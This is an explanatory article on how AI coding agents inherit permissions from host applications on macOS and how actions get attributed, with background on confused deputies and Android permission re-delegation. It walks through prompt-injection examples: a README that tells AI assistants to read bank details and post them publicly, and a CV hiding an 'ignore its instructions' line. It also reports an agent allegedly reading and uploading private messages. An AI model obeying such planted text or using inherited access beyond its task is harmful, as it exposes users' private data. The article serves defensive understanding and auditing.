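# Inherited permissions and action attribution for AI agents running inside trusted applications

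## How an AI agent comes to act with another program's permissions

An AI agent running on a person's computer seldom has its own permissions. It uses permissions that the person gave to something else, usually the terminal, code editor or browser in which the agent started, and the computer's records may show that application or the person instead of the agent. The trusted program in which an agent starts is its *host application*. A permission that the agent can use only because its host application or its user holds it is an *inherited permission*. *Attribution* means establishing from evidence which person or program performed an action, and for whom.

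### One file, read through Terminal

Suppose a developer works on a Mac in Terminal, the application in which users type commands. macOS restricts access to certain folders, including Desktop, Documents and Downloads, and some time ago this interfered with the developer's command-line tools. The developer therefore added Terminal to the Full Disk Access list in the Privacy & Security settings. This is the usual remedy, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025), because Terminal's setting normally covers the tools a user runs in it.

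Today the developer goes to the Documents folder in Terminal, starts a coding agent there and asks it to summarize the notes for a project. While looking for the notes, the agent runs `cat`, a command that prints a file's contents, on a text file that happens to hold bank details. The Mac shows no permission dialog, and the agent may not ask for approval either. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code lists `cat` among the read-only commands that run without a prompt even in manual mode, the stricter setting in which the agent asks before editing files or running tests.

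The permission in use was Terminal's. Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), the part of macOS that guards private data, traces a command back to an application and applies that application's settings. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) explains that TCC applies Terminal's settings to commands run in Terminal.

The record attributes access in the same way. The Eclectic Light Company's *How privacy protection is enforced through the Attribution Chain* (2018) prints the log entries from an attempt to list the contents of the calendar folder with the command `ls`. They showed `ls` as the program requesting access and Terminal as the responsible application. Once Terminal had Full Disk Access, the system approved the request without a dialog. The chain went directly from `ls` to Terminal and omitted the shell, the program inside Terminal that interprets typed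 commands and had started `ls`.

An agent is in roughly the same position as that shell, so the log for the bank file should list `cat` and Terminal but not the agent. This is an inference, because the 2018 test used an ordinary command that a person had typed. But the site's 2025 article gives the same rule for Terminal, and the rule doesn't depend on who chose the command.

Other host applications behave similarly. Qt's *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process* describes a small test program that, when launched from iTerm, another terminal, triggered a consent dialog requesting access for iTerm. The editors Visual Studio Code and CLion were also the *responsible process*, the process to which macOS assigns a privacy request, for programs started inside them. There are exceptions. In the Apple developer forum thread *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder*, drewolbrich reported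 entries from February 2026 in the Mac's database of consents that contained the file path of the agent's own executable instead of the name of Xcode, the Apple code editor that hosted it. This is one user's report about one version, but it is reason enough to check which program is recorded rather than assume it is the host.

### Accounts, processes and permissions

A *process* is a running program. When one process starts another, the new one is called a *child process* of the first. In the example, Terminal starts a shell, the shell starts the agent, and the agent starts `cat`, perhaps through another shell. All of them run under the developer's *user account*, the identity that the operating system links to files and access rights.

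A *principal* is a person, program or account to which a system assigns permissions and actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists the human user, the organization that deploys the agent, the agent, its sub-agents and the tools it calls as principals. But the Mac in the example worked with a user account and an application, and had no entry for the agent.

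A *permission* is a rule that lets a principal do something to a resource, such as read a file. *Consent* is the user's agreement, given in a dialog or in the settings, that an application may use something private. On a Mac, a program may need both. File permissions belong to the file and apply to every program that tries to open it. Privacy consent belongs to the application and cannot override a file permission that denies access. The agent in the example needed both. It had file permission because the developer owns the file, and it had consent through Terminal.

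A *credential* is a secret, such as a password, key or access token, that a program presents to prove which principal it acts for. A *log* is a record that a system writes as events happen.

The developer's one decision about Terminal applied so widely because of an old design. Felt, Wang and colleagues explain in *Permission Re-Delegation* that on traditional multi-user systems such as Windows and Linux, an application runs in the user's name and inherits the user's access. Phones and browsers later began giving each application its own permissions, assuming that any application might be malicious. macOS has added something like the phone model on top of the older one, but it treats everything a person runs in Terminal as part of Terminal.

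### How a tool call becomes a command

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops digital identity standards, distinguishes AI agents from chatbots by their ability to act. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can pursue a goal by acting on decisions that the model makes while it is running.

The model inside an agent only produces text. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of coding agents, describes how that text leads to action. The agent's software gathers the developer's request and relevant project files into one block of text, the context window, and sends it to the model. The model returns a *tool call*, structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as the shell tool and the command `cat accounts.txt`. The agent's software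 carries out the call and adds whatever the command prints to the context window, which the model uses to produce the next call.

When the call reaches the operating system, it runs as an ordinary process under the developer's account and looks the same as a command the developer typed. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in manual mode asks before its file tools reach outside the folder where it started, but a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. For the operating system to enforce a limit, users must turn on a sandbox, which restricts shell commands to certain files and network addresses.

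In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They conclude that whatever the model outputs runs with the host user's full authority, whether the output follows the user's request, a tool's result or a downloaded extension. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a task, inherit their parent's permissions. Li and colleagues accept that approval prompts and sandboxes narrow this authority at the agent's boundary, but they object that neither creates a lower level of privilege inside the agent, where text from a stranger could have less power than text from the user.

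### Hardy's compiler

The standard example of a program misusing authority it legitimately holds comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy calls it a nearly true story, with inessential details changed, and places it about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. A user started it by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT and could add the name of a file to receive debugging output. The staff had altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file named (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler the home files license, which let a program write files in its own directory.

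SYSX also held Tymshare's billing information, in the file (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The compiler then asked the operating system to open that file for writing, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the home files license. Tymshare lost the billing information when the debugging output overwrote it.

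The operating system correctly determined that the compiler could write to (SYSX)BILL. It also needed to check whether the *user* could, but nothing in the request would have prompted that check. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. The user lent it his own access by running it, and the license gave it further access. The programmers intended the compiler to use the license for the statistics and the user's access for the debugging output, but a request to open a file contained only a file name, so the compiler could not indicate which authority it was using.

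Hardy then explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse to write output files to other directories, but users have good reasons to put them there. It could refuse to write anything to SYSX, but the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would leave every other sensitive file in the directory exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two.

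Hardy's answer was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but a user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for that file. KeyKOS, the operating system that Hardy's later company built, used capabilities throughout.

A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its own authority for a purpose set by someone who lacks that authority. In the bank file example, Terminal's Full Disk Access resembles the home files license because somebody granted it for one purpose and it then worked for every other purpose too. But nobody in that example was a confused deputy yet, because the developer owned the file and had asked the agent for help, and the agent merely read more than it needed. The example would match the Tymshare case only if the purpose came from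 an outsider.

### Text that steers an agent

An outsider can steer an agent through *prompt injection*, which is text in material the agent reads that acts on it like an instruction from the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may follow that line even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

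The cause is that a language model takes in one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, with no separate channel for instructions. A database can keep a command separate from the values it operates on, and programmers have used that separation to stop a similar attack on databases.

Coding agents read a lot of text from strangers. Jha and colleagues list README files (the introductory notes that come with a software project), issue descriptions, code comments, package metadata, web pages and tool output. Filtering this text is hard because legitimate documentation is full of instructions, such as the commands for installing the software. Jha and colleagues also cite tests in which instructions hidden in outside content triggered unintended tool calls even from highly capable models.

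Suppose the developer's Documents folder contains a project downloaded from the internet, and its README tells AI assistants to read any file with account details and add the contents to a public bug report. The agent runs `cat` on the bank file. The command, user account and consent to Terminal are the same as before, and the privacy log would look the same. But this time the README's author, who has no right to the file, caused the agent to read it. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which untrusted content gains the authority of the human user.

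David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that Hardy's classical confused deputy has a remedy but this kind probably never will, so designers can only reduce the likelihood of confusion and the damage it does. This is a forecast, and many people are working on defenses, but one difference from the Tymshare case supports it. Hardy's compiler always did exactly what its user typed, and the only confusion was over which authority applied. An agent can also confuse whose request it is carrying out. Capabilities would not prevent that second confusion, though they would limit what the agent could reach while following the README.

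### Three routes to someone else's authority

The agent in Terminal got its access because a permitted program started it. The agent was a descendant of Terminal, so macOS applied Terminal's settings to it. Nobody had to trick or even contact another program.

An agent can also get a result by asking a permitted program to act. Felt and colleagues, writing about phones and browsers, use the term *permission re-delegation* for cases where an application with a user-granted permission performs a protected action for an application without it. In their example, an application that may not send text messages calls a function in one that may, and the system sends the message because it checks the second application's permission. They found 15 such vulnerabilities in Android's own core applications. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern between AI agents.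 An agent without a permission sends a request to an agent that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. In a variant, the agent launches a sub-agent to do what it may not do itself. This works only if a sub-agent can receive permissions its parent lacks, but in the three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, sub-agents took on their parent's permissions.

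An agent can also use the user's credentials. Many developers keep access tokens for code hosting or cloud services on their machines, and a service treats an agent that presents such a token as the developer. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) claims that no downstream log can distinguish an action that an agent took with a person's credential from one that the person took. South claims only that agents *often* act indistinguishably from users. Both argue from how credentials work, and neither offers a count of logs. The stronger claim covers only the logs of the services that receive the request, and the developer's own machine may still hold a record of the process that sent it.

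When someone tries to restrict an agent, closing one of these routes leaves the others open. If the developer removes Terminal from the Full Disk Access list, the agent can no longer use that entry to reach protected folders, but the access token still works. Revoking the token doesn't change the agent's access to the folders. Neither step stops another application from acting on the agent's request.

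### Four questions inside "who acted?"

Surapani and colleagues point out that the actor choosing an action, the user who requested the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. For someone reconstructing an incident, it helps to break "who acted?" into four questions:

1. Whose permission did the action use?
2. Which program made the call?
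3. Did a person or the model choose the action?
4. Whose words prompted it?

| Case | Permission used | Program that made the call | Who or what chose the action | Whose words prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer types `cat` in Terminal | Developer's account, Terminal's consent | `cat` | Developer | None but the developer's own |
| Agent runs `cat` while looking for notes | Developer's account, Terminal's consent | `cat`, started by the agent | Model | Developer's |
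| Agent runs `cat` because of the README | Developer's account, Terminal's consent | `cat`, started by the agent | Model | README author's |
| Agent uploads code with the developer's token | Developer's account at the service | Agent's software or a tool it started | Model | Developer's |
| Tymshare's billing file | Compiler's home files license | Compiler | User | User's |

The three `cat` cases have the same permission entry, so a log of permissions alone cannot distinguish them. A record of which process started which would distinguish the developer's own command from the agent's two, but not the agent's honest mistake from the README attack.

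Some entries are simpler than real cases would be. When a model proposes a command and a person approves it with a keystroke, both take part in the choice, and the size of the person's part depends on whether they read the command. In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic now makes the default for interactive terminal sessions, a second model reviews most actions that would otherwise go to the user. Jha and colleagues describe a further stage of autonomy in which the human approves only the finished outcome, such as a set of proposed code changes.

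The hardest question to answer afterwards is whose words led the model to make the call. The developer's request and the README were both in the context window at the time, and both may have contributed. Process records contain neither text. David C advises organizations to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Without records like these, an investigator would have no way to find the sentence in the README.

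## Checking which Mac permissions an agent receives

Before an agent reads anything private, a Mac user can check whose permissions it will use. The user finds the process that macOS treats as responsible for the agent, watches the decisions that macOS logs when the agent opens a file, and compares the results with the privacy settings. The settings alone are not enough, because they omit some programs that have permissions and sometimes show restrictions that no longer apply.

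### What TCC protects

TCC is the macOS service that protects private data. *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024) lists the camera, location, photos, contacts, calendars, the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, and other applications' data among the resources TCC protects. A background program, `tccd`, allows or denies access and stores the user's answers to permission requests in two databases, one for the whole Mac and one for the user's account.

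The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy: protected folders* adds removable and network volumes, iCloud Drive, other cloud storage and Time Machine backups, though the site could not find a complete official list. Its list omits `~/.ssh`, where many developers keep login keys, and project folders kept directly in the home folder. An agent can normally read unlisted folders like these with only the file permissions of the account it runs under, and changing Terminal's privacy settings makes no difference.

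Folder protection also applies only to listing and reading. In the site's test on macOS 26.4, using Insent, a small app written for the purpose, an app without consent could still save a file in Documents if the user's account could. The site's 2025 explainer said that macOS should prompt before a process saves to a protected folder, but the later article is based on a test that anyone can repeat. Refusing an agent access to Documents therefore may not stop it from writing there.

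### From request to stored answer

In The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy: Files & Folders or Full Disk Access?*, the site followed Insent through the system log as it listed the Documents folder and opened a text file. On macOS 26.4 a request went through these steps:

1. The program tries to list a folder or open a file for reading. macOS passes the request to `sandboxd`, a service that restricts what programs can reach, including programs that didn't come from the App Store.
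2. `sandboxd` queries TCC, which works out the *attribution chain*, the path from the program that wants the data to the application whose settings will apply, such as Terminal.
3. TCC checks whether that application has Full Disk Access, which appears in the log as `kTCCServiceSystemPolicyAllFiles`. If it does, the read goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, TCC checks for consent to the particular folder, in this case `kTCCServiceSystemPolicyDocumentsFolder`. System Settings shows this kind of consent under Files & Folders.
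5. If the user has never answered for that application and folder, TCC displays a dialog.
6. TCC stores the answer and applies it to later requests. After a refusal, it blocks the read without asking again.

Turning off a folder under Files & Folders blocks the application from reading it, but turning off Full Disk Access only removes the broad permission, and TCC then applies the folder settings. In one test, the site turned off Insent's access to Documents and then gave it Full Disk Access, which let it read Documents. When the site removed Full Disk Access, the earlier setting blocked Insent from Documents again.

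Removing an application's Full Disk Access doesn't remove consent it already had for individual folders. If Terminal got consent for Documents last year and Full Disk Access this year, an agent in Terminal can still read Documents after the user removes Full Disk Access. Someone trying to restrict an agent therefore needs to check both the Full Disk Access and Files & Folders lists. To make macOS ask again about a folder, the user has to remove the application's entry from Files & Folders, and may have to log out or restart.

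Some access bypasses these steps. When a user picks a file in an Open dialog, double-clicks it or drags it onto an application, macOS takes that as the user's intent and doesn't ask for consent. Tsai's *Privacy & Security Settings Don't Show Intent-Based Access* quotes Howard Oakley of The Eclectic Light Company, who says that opening a protected folder this way lifts the restriction on that folder for that application, though Files & Folders can still show the restriction. Oakley says the access lasts until the user runs `tccutil reset All` and restarts. An editor in which someone once opened Documents may therefore still be able to read it, whatever Settings shows, and so may an agent inside the editor.

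### The inspection procedure

Start the agent in the way it will normally run, from the same terminal or editor, because the launch method can change the result.

1. Look up the agent's process number in Activity Monitor and run the command below, with that number in place of 2232. The line labelled "responsible path" gives the location of the program whose settings TCC will use.

```
sudo launchctl procinfo 2232 | grep responsible
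```

2. Ask the agent to run a harmless command that lasts long enough to inspect, such as `sleep 60`, and look up that process too. An agent can start its commands in a way that separates them from the host application, and then the two results will differ.

3. In another window, start a live view of TCC's log. Then ask the agent to list a protected folder that holds nothing sensitive.

```
log stream --debug --predicate 'subsystem == "com.apple.TCC"'
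```

4. Open Privacy & Security in System Settings and look for the responsible program under Full Disk Access, Files & Folders and any other permission the agent might use, such as screen recording.

Both commands come from a Qt article that predates macOS 27, so it makes sense to test the first one on a program for which the correct result is known, such as a `sleep` command typed in Terminal, before relying on it for an agent.

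The relevant log entry is `AttributionChain`. For Insent, it listed Insent as the "accessing" program and `sandboxd` as the "requesting" one, so the name after "requesting" may be only the service that forwarded the request. An `AUTHREQ_PROMPTING` entry means TCC is about to show a dialog, and the part beginning "Resp" identifies the responsible process. `AUTHREQ_RESULT` gives the outcome, which in The Eclectic Light Company's extracts was 2 when TCC allowed the folder request and 0 when it refused.

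The service name in a log entry can be misleading. When the site chose a folder in Insent's Open dialog, the log recorded a request for screen capture, though Insent has nothing to do with screenshots. The same thing happened on a second try. An investigator who found such an entry beside an agent's name could easily conclude that the agent had captured the screen.

If the log and Settings disagree, the host application may need restarting. The Eclectic Light Company found in a 2018 test of Terminal that a new Full Disk Access setting took effect only after the application had quit and reopened. Agents that run on a schedule, with no terminal or editor open, are harder to trace because there is no obvious application at the end of the chain. The site suggested trying Full Disk Access on the tool first, then the script that calls it, then the shell, and finally any application around them.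 One user had to grant it to `bash` itself, which could also cover other scheduled scripts that run through `bash`.

### One program started three ways

Qt makes development tools, including the code editor Qt Creator. Its investigation used a program called MyApp, which only tried to open the user's calendar folder and printed whether it had succeeded. The name in the consent dialog depended on how MyApp had started, even though its code did not change.

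| How MyApp starts | Responsible process | Name in the dialog | Name stored with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User opens it in Finder | MyApp | MyApp | MyApp |
| User runs it in iTerm | iTerm | iTerm | iTerm |
| A tool starts it with the "disclaim" flag | MyApp | MyApp | MyApp |

Qt's article shows the dialogs for the Finder and iTerm launches, but only the successful result for the disclaimed launch. The names in the disclaimed launch's row follow from the rule that TCC requests permission in the responsible process's name and stores the answer under that process.

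Clicking Allow in the dialog in the second row gives calendar access to iTerm, and any other program that runs in iTerm can normally use that access from then on. If an agent triggers a dialog like this during a task, the user's choice applies to the whole terminal.

Qt found the flag by examining how other development tools start programs. A program started in the debugger LLDB was responsible for itself, even though LLDB was running in a terminal. Qt found the reason in LLDB's source code, in a function named `responsibility_spawnattrs_setdisclaim`. This function sets a flag that makes TCC treat a child process as responsible for itself. Starting a process with this flag is called *disclaiming*. Qt then wrote a small tool, `disclaim`, that starts any program this way.

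This would be an improvement for an agent, because consent dialogs would show the agent's name and the agent would not inherit the terminal's permissions. But the program that starts the agent has to set the flag. System Settings has no option for this, so the user needs either a host application that disclaims its agents or a wrapper like Qt's. Disclaiming affects only privacy consent. The agent still runs under the user's account and can read the same unprotected files and use the same access tokens.

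Qt had started looking into this because Qt Creator was accumulating usage descriptions, short texts explaining why an application needs access to contacts, calendars or photos. Qt Creator didn't need this access itself, but the programs that developers built and ran inside it did. Because Qt Creator was the responsible process, macOS checked it for the descriptions, and a developer's program could not get a permission if Qt Creator lacked the matching description. Qt could delete the descriptions once Qt Creator disclaimed the programs it launched, a change planned for version 7. After that change, some developers' programs no longer inherited certain security exceptions from Qt Creator and had to declare their own.

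The permissions an editor declares are a poor guide to what the editor itself does, because they may be there for the programs inside it, which now include agents. A missing description can also block a request. In the 2018 test, The Eclectic Light Company explained that TCC would refuse a calendar request from an ordinary application without a description and show no dialog, but that Terminal was exempt. Not every resource is treated this way. In the 2026 log, TCC found no description for Documents in Insent and displayed the dialog anyway.

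### The agent that Settings did not list

In Xcode 26.3, which Apple released in February 2026, the Claude agent had its own entries in the TCC database, which is close to what disclaiming is meant to achieve. This is better for attribution than the usual arrangement in Terminal, but it caused a problem for the user.

drewolbrich, the developer who reported the entries, had accidentally refused the agent access to the Desktop. The dialog had come as a surprise, because Xcode's older Claude assistant could already read Desktop files attached to a chat. Apple knew that refusals would persist. Its list of known issues, as iClarified's *Apple Releases Xcode 26.3 With Autonomous AI Agents, Claude 4.6 Support* (2026) summarizes it, tells users to change the permission in System Settings. But the agent did not appear under Files & Folders, so there was nothing to change.

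The developer next tried `tccutil`, Apple's command for resetting privacy decisions. It requires a *bundle identifier*, an application's unique name, such as `com.apple.Terminal`. The agent was a bare executable with only a path, so `tccutil` rejected it. The developer finally succeeded by deleting the agent's rows from the TCC database by hand, stopping `tccd` and restarting Xcode.

Giving an agent a separate identity therefore does not guarantee that the user can control its permissions. The refusal correctly stopped the agent without affecting Xcode, but the user could not see the decision or reverse it by ordinary means. An accidental approval might have been just as hard to find and withdraw, and more serious.

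The cause may be a wider problem with how Settings handles programs that are not packaged as applications. In *How to grant Full Disk Access for binary executables on Tahoe (26.1)* (2025), a user tried to add command-line programs to the Full Disk Access list, but they never appeared in it. Reddy's *Emerging Issue with macOS Tahoe 26.1* describes the same problem among customers of the security company Trellix. Many coding agents are command-line programs of this kind, but the link is only plausible because both reports concern a different list and an earlier version of macOS.

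### A child that did not inherit

Sometimes a child process doesn't receive its parent's permissions. The Apple developer forum thread *TCC Permission Inheritance Failure* comes from a team building workplace monitoring software. Its main application, written in Swift, asked for screen recording, input monitoring and accessibility permissions, then started a Python helper to do the monitoring. The user granted all three permissions to the main application, but the helper could not use them.

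Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support team, replied that macOS generally follows the chain from child to parent to find what Apple calls the responsible code. But the child may do something that breaks the chain, and sometimes macOS doesn't follow it as developers expect. Quinn then tried a similar arrangement on macOS 15.7.1, granting input monitoring to a test application and moving the monitoring into a child process. The monitoring worked without a new dialog. Quinn asked whether the team's helper was meant to keep running after the main application quit. The thread ends there, without an explanation for the failure.

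Even Apple's own engineer could not immediately say why the helper failed, so testers should not expect to predict inherited permissions from the process tree alone. The test has to use the actual agent and host, and it has to cover each permission that matters, because a successful read of Documents is little evidence of whether the agent can record the screen.

### What macOS 27 changed

macOS 27 (Golden Gate) was released on 14 September 2026, followed by version 27.2 on 26 October and a security update, 27.2.1, on 9 November, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Golden Gate* (2026). Version 27.3 makes the largest changes to Full Disk Access but was still in testing at the start of December. AppleInsider expected the final version later that month (*iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available*, 2026).

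**The consent database.** macOS 27 moved the user's TCC database into a protected location. A developer in *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27* could no longer read the old path even with Full Disk Access, and another, in *User TCC DB inaccessible for CI setups*, found that direct edits now seemed impossible. The repair that worked for the Xcode agent therefore probably no longer works. A reader's comment in Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* reports that edits are still possible with System Integrity Protection off, but few people should disable it for this, because it stops even an administrator from altering system files.

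A benefit of the change is that an agent with enough disk access can no longer erase the user's refusal by running the deletion command drewolbrich used. The person whose findings Tsai quotes welcomed the change for much the same reason, because it stops attackers with Full Disk Access from changing the privacy settings this way.

**Other applications' data.** Many Mac applications keep their files in a private folder called a container. According to Apple's release notes, quoted by Tsai, macOS no longer shows a dialog when a program tries to open the container of another developer's application. It denies access by default, and the user can allow it in Settings. Crosley, in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, objects more to the missing dialog than to the denial, because users have no reason to visit that part of Settings unless told to. The restriction also applies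 to Terminal. In *Accessing preferences in another app's sandbox*, a developer using the fourth beta could not edit a screensaver's settings from Terminal, even with `sudo`, which runs a command as administrator.

Apple extended similar protection to some applications that have no container. The person Tsai quotes noticed that Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder but could still open the folder of MacPass, a password manager. This was because `sandboxd` has a built-in list of applications to protect, which Apple apparently means to update remotely. BrowserFairy's *macOS 27*, a help page for a utility that opens links in the right browser profile, reports the same block for Chrome, Brave and Edge, and tells users to restore access under Files & Folders.

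This closes a serious gap for agents, because browser profiles can hold cookies that keep a person logged in to websites. But coverage is uneven, so a user can't assume that a given application is on the list. People who commented on Tsai's post were annoyed that the protection covers Firefox's folder, which contains files that users are supposed to edit. Full Disk Access may not guarantee access either. A user in *macOS Tahoe 26.4* reported that Terminal on macOS 26.4 still could not read files in Documents that another application had marked, despite having Full Disk Access. A user can test access by trying to list the folder from the host application.

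**Control of other applications.** macOS 27.2 has a single switch called Device Control and Data Access. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes Apple's warning that a program with this access can send email, record the screen and monitor the keyboard, among other things. Version 27.3 splits the switch into Accessibility, for assistive technologies that Apple has approved, and System & App Protection Override, for automation. With System & App Protection Override, the user can let an agent control Mail, for example, but not Messages.

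Organizations that manage many Macs had trouble with the transition. In *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, an administrator reported that they could no longer grant accessibility permission with the old type of configuration profile and couldn't get the replacement to work. The day after macOS 27 came out, a contributor to the discussion *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5 device control* (dmccluskey, 2026) pointed to a working method in Jamf, a common management product.

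On 2 October 2026 Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access, giving the growing autonomy of AI agents as a reason (quoted in Gruber, 2026, *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*). Apple named no product. Gruber and Heer (2026, *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*) both connect the announcement with a complaint by the journalist Jason Aten that Meta's agent Muse had read and uploaded his private messages without permission. The facts remain disputed. The developer Jeff Johnson tried to reproduce the incident and concluded that Aten must have granted Muse Full Disk Access at some point, while Heer found Aten's account too confusing to follow.

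*Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) reports that in the second beta of 27.3, the default button for a new request is Choose Folders. A user who wants to grant everything must click Bypass System Protections, confirm each type of data separately and enter a password. According to *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026), the menu bar also lists the applications that have Full Disk Access. Viticci notes that Apple's own assistant, Siri, has comparable access but does not appear in the Full Disk Access settings.

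These changes make users less likely to grant access carelessly, but they apply only to new requests. Apple has kept every permission that users granted before the update, so a developer who added Terminal years ago will see none of the new warnings. The sources describing 27.3 also don't report any change to how TCC identifies the responsible process. If that hasn't changed, the menu bar will list Terminal when an agent running inside it uses the access.

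Tsai also objects that applications still can't specify which folders they need or detect which ones the user chose, and that there is no read-only option. Tsai still hears from customers whose applications don't appear in the lists, and says that resetting permissions with `tccutil` often fails to fix the problem.

### Terminal, editor or helper

Granting Full Disk Access to Terminal is the easiest option, but it exposes the most because every command-line tool run there gets the same access. The Eclectic Light Company warns that this helps attackers who trick people into pasting malicious commands. Jeff Johnson, quoted in Tsai's *Terminal and Full Disk Access* (2022), pointed out that any application outside Apple's sandbox could also open a script in Terminal, and the script would run with Terminal's permissions. An agent in an editor without access to Documents could perhaps reach that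 folder the same way. Johnson was writing about a much older version of macOS, so this too needs a test, but the possibility is a good reason to remove the grant as soon as the job that needed it is done.

A permission granted to the editor does not extend to commands run in a separate terminal. Programs started inside the editor can still use it, though, because macOS treats editors such as Visual Studio Code as responsible for those programs. A permission meant for an agent could therefore also apply to the project's own code, including code from strangers, when the developer runs it in the editor. Using a second editor only for agent work would reduce this risk but be somewhat inconvenient.

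The third choice is a dedicated helper, a small application with its own name and signature that holds the permission and does the work that needs it. *macOS permissions*, from the documentation of the AI agent project OpenClaw, recommends this for accessibility permission. Its main warning is about `node`, the program that runs JavaScript tools, including many agents. If a user grants accessibility to `node`, every other JavaScript package that runs through the same copy, potentially hundreds of them, may also be able to control the Mac's applications, even though Settings lists only `node`.

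A helper takes more care to set up. According to OpenClaw, TCC ties a permission to the application's signature, bundle identifier and location on disk, and may treat the application as new if any of them changes. Developers who build their own helper need a proper signing certificate, because a temporary signature changes with every build and macOS then stops applying the earlier consent. The helper can also lose its separate identity if the agent starts it as an ordinary child process in Terminal, because Terminal may then become responsible for it. Opening the helper as an application, or starting it with the disclaim flag, should prevent this, and `launchctl procinfo` will show whether it did.

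For occasional work, the safest choice is often to grant nothing and copy the files the agent needs into an unprotected folder, which OpenClaw also suggests. If an agent regularly needs protected data, a signed helper with access to particular folders is the best of the three, because Settings and the log then show a name specific to the agent's work. This holds only if the helper's developer restricts which programs can send it requests, since any program that can do so can use its permissions.

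## Limiting permissions when one program acts for another

In 2011, researchers demonstrated on Android how programs can exploit a helper that accepts requests from any program. As a general remedy, they proposed that the operating system reduce a program's permissions while it acts for a less privileged program. Several recent designs for AI agents use a similar rule. The rule works well for requests between programs, but the 2011 design deliberately ignores replies, and prompt injection often reaches an agent through a reply.

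### Attacks through Android's own applications

Felt and colleagues surveyed 872 Android applications: the 16 that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free ones in the Android Market and the 100 most popular paid ones. Every application has a manifest, a file that lists the permissions the application requests and the components that other applications can call. Of the manifests, 320 (37%) listed both sensitive permissions and a background component that any application could call.

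This figure measures only exposure. An exposed component may do nothing sensitive, or it may check its caller while running, which the manifest would not show. Such checks probably make little difference, because in a random sample of 50 applications with public components, the researchers found only one that protected a background component this way.

To find actual vulnerabilities, the team wrote a tool that disassembled the 11 exposed system applications, mapped which functions called which, and searched for paths from a public component to a protected system call. They then built attacks on those paths and exploited 15 vulnerabilities in 5 of the 16 system applications without the user seeing anything.

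The attack on Settings took little skill. When the user pressed the Wi-Fi button, the Settings screen sent a message to another component of Settings, which switched Wi-Fi on or off. That component also controlled Bluetooth and GPS tracking, and it accepted messages from any application. An application with no permissions could therefore send the same message, and Android would allow the change because Settings had the necessary permissions. Desk Clock had a similar fault. A request for an alarm with no end time made the phone ring and vibrate until the user killed the process.

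The tool probably missed some paths because it could not follow functions that one class inherits from another, or callbacks, which are functions that a program hands over for later use. Android's permission documentation was incomplete, so the researchers could search for only some of the protected calls. They also counted only attacks whose effects they could verify. The count of fifteen is therefore a minimum for the 11 system applications. It does not show how many of the other 309 exposed applications were vulnerable, since the researchers did not attack those.

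### The same fault in later versions

In *Semi-Automated Evaluation of Access Control Enforcement in the Android Platform* (2020), Gorski looked for re-delegation in Android's system services, the background programs that do protected work for applications. Gorski's tool, ARF (Android Re-Delegation Finder), found 15,483 chains of calls in Android 8.1 in which the first function checked fewer permissions than the last. Because a long chain can be faulty only if one of its links is, Gorski examined the links first, which left 2,816 cases. Filtering out patterns very unlikely to be harmful left 490.

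After reading the code for all 490 paths, Gorski judged 170 vulnerable. These 170 began at 86 functions, 14 of which lacked some other kind of check. Gorski had not written working attacks and was still discussing the findings with Google, so they are less certain than the 15 from 2011.

The underlying problem was that Android did not preserve the identity of the original caller. When an application calls one service and that service calls another in a different process, the second service can identify only the first service as its caller. For example, the function `whitelistAppTemporarily` made no checks before calling another function that gives an application network access and lets it keep the phone awake. The second function requires a permission that ordinary applications cannot get, but the service calling it had that permission.

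More recent versions of Android have related problems. In *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026) scanned 5.97 million applications and found 307 pairs from different developers in which one application could obtain contacts, text messages, location or other private data through the other. The only barrier was a permission that Android grants automatically to any application that requests it. In tests on Android 16, a probe application retrieved such data, and Android's access log attributed the read to the application that had the user's consent rather than to the probe. Similarly, macOS can attribute an agent's action to Terminal.

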